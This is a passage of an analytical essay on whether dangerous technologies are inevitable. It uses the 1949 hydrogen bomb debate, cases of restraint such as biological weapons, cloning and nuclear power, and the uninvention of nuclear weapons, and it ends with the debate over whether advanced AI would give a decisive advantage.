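When the Second World War ended, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came four years and six weeks after the first American test. But the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. Some wanted to respond by building a much larger weapon, then known as the Super.

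A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Adding more fuel makes the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949.

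The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. A single bomb could do damage over hundreds of square miles. None of the eight committee members who took part supported such an effort. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, since the same report called for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield and suggested studying how to produce more bomb material.

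The members disagreed about whether an American promise not to build the weapon should have conditions, so they attached two statements:

- **Majority annex.** Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment. They thought the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, an American programme would not have deterred it, and the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer an attack about as effectively.
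- **Minority annex.** Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to renounce it and invite other countries to make the same pledge. Even without inspectors, they thought, existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke its word.

These are two different objections to P3. The majority denied that the hydrogen bomb would give a decisive advantage over a country that already had many atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi agreed, and added a form of verification. This verification was better than it may sound, because the committee thought that nobody could be confident in a design without a full test. A country could do research in secret but would probably reveal itself before it had a reliable weapon. The committee made these judgements before anyone knew the outcome.

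Supporters of the bomb included Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the Commission's five members. They argued that Soviet success was only a matter of time, and that if the United States held back, it would at best become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Commission acknowledged that it could not settle the matter itself in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

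On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. According to Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, he did so partly because the secret debate had reached the newspapers by the end of 1949.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Government order to develop a hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | February 1950 |
| First test of a weapon with limited fusion | Spring 1951 | August 1953 (about 400 kilotons) |
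| First test of a hydrogen bomb with no upper limit on its power | 1 November 1952 (10 megatons) | 22 November 1955 (more than a megaton) |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The American device of 1952 was too cumbersome to use as a weapon. The United States tested a more practical design, of 15 megatons, on 1 March 1954.

### Whether the United States could have waited

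York argued in his article, and in his book *The Advisors* (1976), that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. If Truman had held back and the Soviet Union had not, he argued, the Soviet test of August 1953 would still have happened when it did, and American instruments would have detected it. The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb in November 1952, so the Soviet Union would only have caught up.

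The test would have led to a large American programme with faster computers and more experimental data than in 1950. York estimates that this programme would have produced a full hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its own in November 1955. The United States would then have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York thinks a gap of this size would not have mattered, because countries usually need several years to go from a first test to a large arsenal, and the United States had more production capacity.

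York thinks it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because it would have had no American success to learn from. A longer delay might also have given Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, a chance to agree on a ban. York thinks the chance of a ban was well below even but worth a small risk.

Soviet records published later support part of his case. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, writes in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that reports of the American test of March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective method existed. They found it that March and April. Some of them had been looking for a similar method since 1952, before the first big American test, so it's hard to say how much longer they would have taken without the reports.

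The same records show that the Soviet programme did not begin as a reply to Truman. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Goncharov describes a group of theorists at work in Moscow by June 1946. The Soviet government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible on 10 June 1948, almost twenty months before Truman's decision. In autumn 1948, Andrei Sakharov thought of the design used in the 1953 test. An American promise in 1950 would have come too late to prevent the programme and probably would not have stopped it. A *Research note* in *International Security* broadly supports York's analysis, but adds that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus.

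This evidence counts against the hope that the United States could lead by example. It does not refute York, who assumed that the Soviet Union would carry on. The Soviet Union would probably have built some kind of hydrogen bomb anyway, but it doesn't follow that the United States had to start in 1950. P3 also requires that coming second would have been disastrous, and York gives good reasons to doubt that.

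The weakest part of York's argument is his timetable. The American programme made little progress until early 1951, when Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea. A witness quoted in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* compared Teller's contribution to relativity, calling it a discovery "for which you cannot plan". If so, nobody can be sure that Americans starting in 1953 would have had the idea within two or three years. The Soviet Union might have been the only country with the weapon for more than five months, and American fission bombs would have had to deter it in the meantime.

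### Oppenheimer's two statements

Oppenheimer gave two famous explanations of why scientists build such weapons, and neither relies on a rival. He gave one to his former colleagues at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, in a speech reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He began with the reasons people had given for joining the project. They feared the enemy would get the bomb first, though this fear "wore off a little" as victory became certain. They were curious or wanted adventure. Some thought the world ought to know that such weapons were possible, and some thought the United States was the country least likely to cause a disaster with them. Oppenheimer said he had probably given all these reasons himself at one time or another.

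He then said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". Scientists, he said, believe that it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity the greatest possible power over it, so "you cannot stop such a thing". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History introduces its extracts, *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, by saying that he justified the pursuit of the bomb as inevitable. That describes this passage fairly, but later in the speech Oppenheimer proposed an international commission on atomic energy and an agreement that "no bombs be made". He apparently thought that governments could still choose not to make bombs, even if scientists could not stop themselves from discovering how.

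Rotblat's departure shows that the necessity did not apply to every scientist. The wish to understand nature also does not explain the factories at Oak Ridge, which a government chose to fund.

Oppenheimer made the other statement in April 1954, at the hearing on his security clearance. When asked why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and then gone along with it, he answered that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said people argue about what to do with it only after it works, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He could not imagine that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if its writers had known what they knew by early 1951. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript (Polenberg, 2002), includes a similar remark from later that week, that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue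 about that".

People often quote this as a confession that he let elegant physics override his conscience. A more charitable reading is that his 1949 advice depended partly on doubts about whether the bomb would work. If it could work, the Soviet Union could also build it, and holding back was riskier. But the majority annex said that the bomb should never be produced because of what it would do to civilians, and a better design doesn't answer that objection. In the same testimony, Oppenheimer said that the world would be somewhat safer if both countries could have avoided the weapon.

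If scientists build weapons because the problems attract them, removing the rival may not be enough to stop them. It would probably end their funding, though, since governments do not usually spend billions on a weapon just because it is technically sweet.

### Whether replaceability removes blame

C2, the conclusion that whoever builds the technology is not to blame, conflicts with the usual reason governments give for racing, which is that it matters greatly who gets the weapon first. If that is true, the builder changes the outcome and is responsible for the change, good or bad. If it is false, the builder may be replaceable but has lost the main reason for building the weapon. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler were offering a justification, that they were preventing something worse, rather than C2's excuse that their work made no difference.

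C2 relies on the moral premise that people bear no blame for harm that would have happened without them. If a ten-member firing squad shoots an innocent prisoner, any one member could have refused and the prisoner would still have died. The premise therefore implies that none of the ten is to blame, a conclusion most people would reject. A defender might reply that the ten act together, whereas a scientist who turns down a job is replaced by a stranger.

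The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case of that kind in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. If only outcomes matter, George should apparently accept, and may do some good by working slowly. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out each person's special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who agrees with Williams can accept that Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb and still think he was right to leave.

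Even if only outcomes matter, a builder is rarely fully replaceable, because a replacement usually takes time. Suppose a weapon brings a 1% risk of a catastrophic war in each year that it exists. Someone who brings it forward by ten years adds nearly ten percentage points to the risk. Bringing it forward by a month adds about 0.08 points, which is about 80,000 deaths on average if the war would kill 100 million people. A delay can also do harm, for example by prolonging another war or letting a worse government finish first. The builder has to weigh these effects even if someone else would have built the weapon eventually.

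Builders can also differ in what they do with the weapon. A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would very probably have been worse than an American one. But the comparison has to be with the rival who would actually have built the bomb next. By 1945 that was the Soviet Union, which built its first bomb with the help of stolen American designs. Trying to get ahead of a dangerous rival can therefore help that rival get the weapon sooner.

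Both sides can also use this argument at once. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) reports that Soviet officials thought the hydrogen bomb was necessary to counter an "American threat". The two governments could both be right that a rival's bomb would be worse for their own country than one they built themselves. At most one could be right that the rival's bomb would be worse for the world, and each had an obvious reason to think its own claim was correct.

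Rotblat's departure did not visibly delay the bomb, but if several people working on implosion had left with him, the plutonium bomb might not have been ready in 1945. Security officers silenced Rotblat, which made others less likely to follow him, so his colleagues could go on believing, more or less correctly, that the project would continue without them.

### Belief in a race as a cause of the race

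In the table with verification, each state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the chance of detection is only 50%, so that a state should hold back if it thinks its rival will probably do the same. If each state thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both will hold back. If each thinks the chance is 40%, both will build, and each will take the other's programme as proof that it was right. The states could have the same weapons, interests and leaders in both cases.

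The hydrogen bomb partly fits this pattern. American work on it had a low priority before 1950 and had produced no practical result. But Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* traces the start of the Soviet project to intelligence about that work in 1945. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed account of American ideas. According to Goncharov, Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States might be making major advances, and their order of June 1948 followed. In the United States, supporters of the bomb argued in 1949 that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Each government was responding to a real programme but overestimated how advanced it was.

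The belief was not the only cause. The United States and the Soviet Union were already enemies, and Stalin might have wanted the weapon even if no American had thought of it. A government that believes in a race also can't start one unless its rival responds. The Allies raced Germany for three years without drawing it into a full-scale effort, perhaps because Allied secrecy kept German leaders from learning much about the Manhattan Project. German secrecy also kept the Allies from seeing that Germany had no such effort.

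Accurate information can therefore help a government a great deal before it commits itself, but it helps less afterwards if the people involved have other reasons to continue. The Americans did not slow their missile programme when they learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles. Governments can also disbelieve good news. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and closed the American programme, but Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

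## Technologies that were forgone, stopped or delayed

President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is an example of technological restraint, a decision to forgo, stop or delay a technology that people could develop and that someone has reason to want. Restraint is the main evidence against P3, the premise that rivals cannot afford to forgo an invention that gives a decisive advantage. It takes several forms:

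- Never developing a technology. Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.
- Stopping after developing it. South Africa built atomic bombs and then dismantled them.
- Delaying it. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975.
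- Limiting its spread. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, although five are allowed to keep theirs for the time being.

C1 is the claim that someone will build the technology, so only a technology that nobody ever develops would contradict it outright. Limits on a weapon's spread can still count against P3, because they show that some countries live without a weapon their rivals have. A delay is compatible with both claims, but it undermines the argument that trying to slow a technology is pointless.

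### Searches for cases of restraint

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, has looked for cases in which people resisted a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a strict criterion. Someone must have had reason to expect substantial value from the technology, and must have held back over harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it might lose money does not count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases that the group has investigated:

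| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 |

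Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. A few scientists can have a large influence early on. Climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, who edited a major climate journal, published a paper on it in 2006. Within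 two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa is least sure about who would have received the value. Faster vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have sold about as many doses two months later. The temptation may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This matters for P3, which is about the advantage to the decision-maker. The estimates are also rough. Korzekwa puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year for some countries, which is above the range in the table.

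Katja Grace, who also works at AI Impacts, argues more broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She says most possible machines are useless, and concern about safety or ethics has slowed many of the useful ones. One of her examples is that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A is a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

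Grace also thinks the economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that a valuable invention can be delayed for years, but it isn't an example of restraint, because nobody decided to hold penicillin back. Grace also criticises the habit of treating any economic incentive as irresistible and any delay as worthless unless it lasts forever.

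In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines restraint more narrowly, as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His examples include both delays and abandoned projects. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further analysis.

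Some of these cases are weaker evidence than others, because a case counts against P3 only if people knowingly gave up a large advantage. The sawmill investors misunderstood the law, and a 10-gigaton bomb would have been of little use to a country that already had hydrogen bombs. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but its heavy batteries and short range may explain it better.

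### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten such countries by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were probably seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and there are nine today.

According to Verfassungsblog, governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built bombs, so around 70% of the programmes ended without one. Some of these had hardly begun, though, which made them easier to abandon than a programme that had already produced weapons.

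Nuclear weapons potentially offered an enormous advantage to a country with a nuclear-armed enemy, but many such countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan had nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, and the United States used their dependence on it to make them stop.

Verification has worked fairly well. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the nuclear material at sites that countries declare, but they missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

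South Africa built six uranium bombs. Soon after taking office in 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them. The country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. By then Cuban troops had left nearby Angola, the Cold War was over, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. The government may also not have wanted its successors to inherit them. Inspectors checked the government's account by comparing the enrichment plant's records with the stock of uranium. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that American intelligence had known of the programme and could monitor it in reasonable detail, although it was small and secret.

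A government can give up a working bomb, as South Africa did. But de Klerk did so when the threat had faded, so a defender of P3 can argue that the bomb no longer gave the country much of an advantage.

### Biological weapons

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. American officials saw little advantage in them and considered them unreliable, since the wind can blow germs the wrong way and an infected army can fight on for days before it falls ill. The United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons instead, and it did not want to encourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford.

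The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Verification would be difficult even with inspectors, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then broke it. From about 1973 it hid much of its biological weapons programme inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

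This is strong evidence that a ban nobody can verify may fail. It also counts against P3, because the United States suffered no obvious harm from holding back for two decades while its main rival cheated. A defender of P3 could answer that biological weapons gave no decisive advantage over a country with nuclear weapons. That is probably right, but the Soviet Union built biological weapons anyway. So governments can race for other reasons, and proving that a weapon isn't decisive may not stop them.

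### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Cloning a person therefore seems possible, though dangerous for the child. Nobody is known to have done it, and many countries forbid it. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34.

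Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none of the 96 explicitly allowed them.

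Grace considers these technologies notable because countries barely pursue them even without an agreement, although she thinks they would make a country more competitive. Any advantage would come slowly, since the children would have to grow up first. The technologies also have substitutes. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested.

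A government would find it hard to check every fertility clinic, so restraint in editing human embryos depends largely on doctors, scientists and the institutions that employ them. One person can break the rules, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies, but this did not force anyone else to do the same. It is too early to call this restraint permanent, because several American start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing.

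### Nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power has had different results in different countries. In 1964 an electricity company abandoned a planned plant at Bodega Bay, California, after local protests. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and closed its last three reactors in 2023. France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

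Limiting the number of plants also made it harder to improve them. For many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If the fraction is r and the starting cost is C, the cost after n doublings is

C × (1 − r)^n

With r at 20%, ten doublings cut the cost by 89%. Korzekwa reports that nuclear plants followed such a curve until about 1970. Costs then rose in the United States and, much more gradually, in France. He blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in American construction costs. Regulation is probably only part of the explanation, since Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that falling productivity on building sites was also a major cause.

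Giving up nuclear power meant forgoing large savings in money and lives, since burning coal causes deadly air pollution, but the loss was small relative to a national economy. Coal, gas and hydroelectric plants were ready substitutes. Countries had little need to verify what others were doing. Italy could close its reactors without knowing what France was doing, and could even buy French electricity. Countries can also reverse the decision, as Belgium did in 2025 when its parliament repealed a law requiring a nuclear phase-out.

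### The argument from substitutes

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, respond to the example of nuclear power by arguing that a technology is easy to restrict when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. They argue that the real test is whether a technology with no substitute can be restricted. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any conventional weapon, and many countries developed and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread.

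The argument is stronger than it may first seem because it changes how to measure what people gave up. The cost of forgoing a technology is its value minus the value of the best substitute. If reactors would provide electricity worth $100 billion a year and coal plants could provide $90 billion worth, giving up the reactors costs only $10 billion a year. People may therefore have restricted many valuable technologies without ever giving up much. Those cases would then provide little evidence about whether people would forgo a technology that nothing else can replace.

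Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is a counterexample to the idea that people develop everything they can. But they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. They also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage, but they deny that people can forgo it entirely.

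The table compares what the argument would predict with what happened.

| Case | Possible substitute | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Other fuels and imported electricity | Restraint | Restraint |
| Nuclear weapons in West Germany and Japan | American protection | Restraint | Restraint |
| Nuclear weapons in Britain and France | American protection | Restraint | Both built them |
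| Biological weapons in the United States | Nuclear weapons | Restraint | Restraint |
| Biological weapons in the Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons | Restraint | A large secret programme |
| Human cloning | Other fertility treatments | Restraint | Restraint so far |

The argument fits most of the cases, but three countries had a substitute and still did not show restraint. A defender could say that Britain and France didn't fully trust American protection. That is true of France at least, but people can find this kind of explanation for almost any outcome once they know it.

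The other half of the argument, that people always build a technology with no substitute, rests mainly on the atomic bomb. Maas offers a possible counterexample in Japan's restrictions on guns under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Nothing could fully replace guns in war, yet Japan fell behind Europe in developing them. Many villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals, however, so Maas's word "ban" is too strong. The shoguns had also ended Japan's civil wars and faced no serious foreign threat for most of the period. This suggests that a technology's advantage is decisive only when there is a rival to use it against.

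### Measuring the advantage beforehand

Drago objects that defenders of P3 decide whether an advantage was decisive only once they know the outcome. The objection applies to how people use P3 rather than to P3 itself, because a forecaster can estimate an advantage in advance. The forecaster would have to say who gains the advantage, compared with what substitute and over what period, and how large it must be to count as decisive. For example, suppose a decisive technology is one that would make a country's economy twice as large as its rival's within ten years, starting from equal size. The country's economy would then have to grow about 7% a year faster than the rival's.

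Few technologies would pass this test. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam power added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, in the mid-nineteenth century. Over ten years, that comes to about 4%. Steam changed the world economy, but a country that adopted it ten years late would not have been ruined, so by this standard the steam engine is not an example of P3.

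Military advantages are harder to measure in advance, and experts may disagree about them, as they did about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Historians can instead look in the archives for what governments believed at the time. The best counterexample to P3 would be a government that thought a weapon would be decisive, knew it could build one, had nobody to protect it, and still chose not to. None of the four cases clearly fits, though Sweden comes fairly close. It had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s and no formal ally, but gave up the idea of a bomb and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Swedish leaders probably expected American help in a war, though.

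P3 is therefore consistent with these cases if "decisive" is defined strictly, but it then applies to very few technologies. Anyone who relies on P3 has to show that the technology in question is one of them.

### Renewable energy as steering

Governments can also help create a substitute. Drago's example is renewable energy, which for a long time was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. People worried about climate change persuaded governments to subsidise it, and it eventually became cheap enough to compete. He calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

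The cost formula for nuclear plants explains how this can work. Costs fall each time production doubles, but private buyers may not pay for the first few doublings. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand. By buying expensive panels early, German consumers helped make later ones cheap for everyone. Renewables now produce about a third of the world's electricity. Drago's figure of close to half is closer to their share of generating capacity.

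The solar example is a good reply to the argument from substitutes, because it shows that a lack of substitutes need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence against inevitability in general, since solar panels might eventually have become cheap without subsidies, and the world still burns large amounts of coal, oil and gas. It shows that governments can change which technology becomes cheap first, perhaps bringing one forward by decades, but not that they can keep a dangerous technology from existing. A substitute for a weapon may also be harder to find, since a government wants a weapon partly because its rivals lack anything as good.

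### Whether people can uninvent the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could, in an important but qualified sense, uninvent the bomb. People often call nuclear disarmament impossible because they think nobody can do this. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a familiar example. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their skills would disappear, and a later generation would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

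Their newspaper article gives several pieces of evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American designers interviewed by Mackenzie and Spinardi insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had the full range of experience.

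A later American case supports them. In the early 2000s engineers needed more Fogbank, a secret material, to refurbish old warheads. The factory had closed, most of the people who knew the process had left, and the records were incomplete. The engineers took years to make it again, partly because nobody had realised that an impurity in the original ingredients was essential.

Other evidence suggests that relearning would not be so hard. The Soviet Union was slow to copy the bomb partly because it was short of uranium and plutonium took effort to produce. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s, in which three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons designed an implosion bomb from unclassified information within about three years. The laboratory's experts thought it would probably have worked.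 The physicists did not have to build the bomb, so the experiment tested only part of the skill required. MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that someone willing to take short cuts could make a crude bomb fairly quickly.

Losing the skills might have mixed effects on disarmament. Some supporters of disarmament think that countries without bombs could still deter each other by being able to rebuild them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* contrasts the writer Jonathan Schell, who thought nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, with Christopher Ford, a former American official. Ford warns that what a country once knew can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". Governments that take his warning seriously may keep their designers at work as a precaution, which would preserve the skills.

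Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that losing tacit knowledge is only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Countries would also have to dismantle the institutions and supply chains that support the weapons, change how people think about them, and set up new forms of oversight. Even then, they could probably rebuild a bomb eventually, especially since they would know that it works. But if rebuilding took several years, inspectors would have more time to notice and other governments would have more time to respond.

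### Why the record is incomplete

Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while an idea that officials rejected early may appear only in a footnote. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when people gave it up because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

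Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 50 and gave up 50. If records survive for 90% of those they built but only 20% of those they gave up, historians will know of 45 that were built and 10 that were given up, so restraint will seem to have happened 18% of the time instead of 50%.

Researchers who search for restraint can make the opposite mistake. Engineers abandon many projects because they don't work, and officials may later describe the decision as a moral one. If researchers added fifteen such projects to the ten real cases, most of their 25 examples of restraint would be false. Lists of restraint, like Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiples, also omit the total number of technologies people considered, so neither the 160 cases on Maas's list nor the three that AI Impacts investigated can show how often restraint succeeds.

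To estimate a rate, researchers would need to start with proposals instead of outcomes. They could take every new weapon that a defence ministry's scientists recommended in a given year, record how valuable and feasible officials thought each one was, and then find out what became of it. Many of the files they would need are probably still secret.

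## Applying the two analogies to AI

P4 is the premise that advanced AI would give a decisive advantage, one so large that those who go without AI cannot compete. The histories of the steam engine and the atomic bomb cannot establish P4, because it is a claim about what AI can do. They are more useful for judging how companies and governments would behave if P4 were true.

### The case for full automation

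Barnett and colleagues argue for P4 in their October 2025 essay for Mechanize. They say that a machine could in principle do any task, so AI could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work. They expect this to produce such rapid growth that a nation that refused AI would soon fall far behind the rest of the world.

Barnett and colleagues also think the form of AI is settled. Some developers hope to build tools that help workers rather than build agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole jobs by themselves. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice and use cleaning as an example. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm would help a cleaner, but each room would still need a person. Robots that clean alone remove that limit, so a factory could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once.

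A simple formula shows the strength of this argument. Suppose every task in a job must be finished, and machines take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast as people. The whole job then goes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast as before.

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if they are 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
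| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When machines are very fast, the last 1% of human work halves the speed of the job, so companies would have a strong reason to remove it. But the table also shows that automating half the work could nearly double output. If a country did this throughout its economy within ten years while a rival used no AI, it would come close to meeting the earlier test of a decisive advantage, which was an economy twice the size of the rival's.

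That last condition matters because a country can use AI without inventing it. Mine owners around Liège, for example, bought a Newcomen engine, which had been invented elsewhere. If nations that refuse AI fall behind, that explains why AI would spread once it exists. But the risk of falling behind gives a government a reason to race for the first advanced system only if the government expects the winner to keep the technology to itself or gain a lead that latecomers can never close.

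### What the critics answer

In a reply published three weeks after the Mechanize essay, Drago accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones but thinks people can choose among those within reach. For example, nothing about how computers work requires tools for attacking them to arrive before tools for defending them.

Drago also argues that today's AI industry resulted from unusual choices. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, although it might have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He thinks these decisions brought general AI forward by decades.

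Drago's "decades" is hard to defend, because attention, the transformer's main ingredient, had been public since 2014, and another team might have found a similar design within a few years. Drago also writes of a billion-dollar donation to OpenAI, but donors had only pledged that sum, and by OpenAI's later account it received well under $200 million. His examples are better evidence that a few decisions changed who leads the field and how open it was at the start.

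His alternative to full automation is AI that helps people do their jobs. It has more potential customers, he argues, because there are many more workers than employers, and developers who sell to many people learn faster what works. He suggests three kinds of product:

- Models trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person alone.
- Cheap models that small firms can run on their own computers.
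- Systems that are superhuman in a single field, as AlphaFold is at predicting the shapes of proteins.

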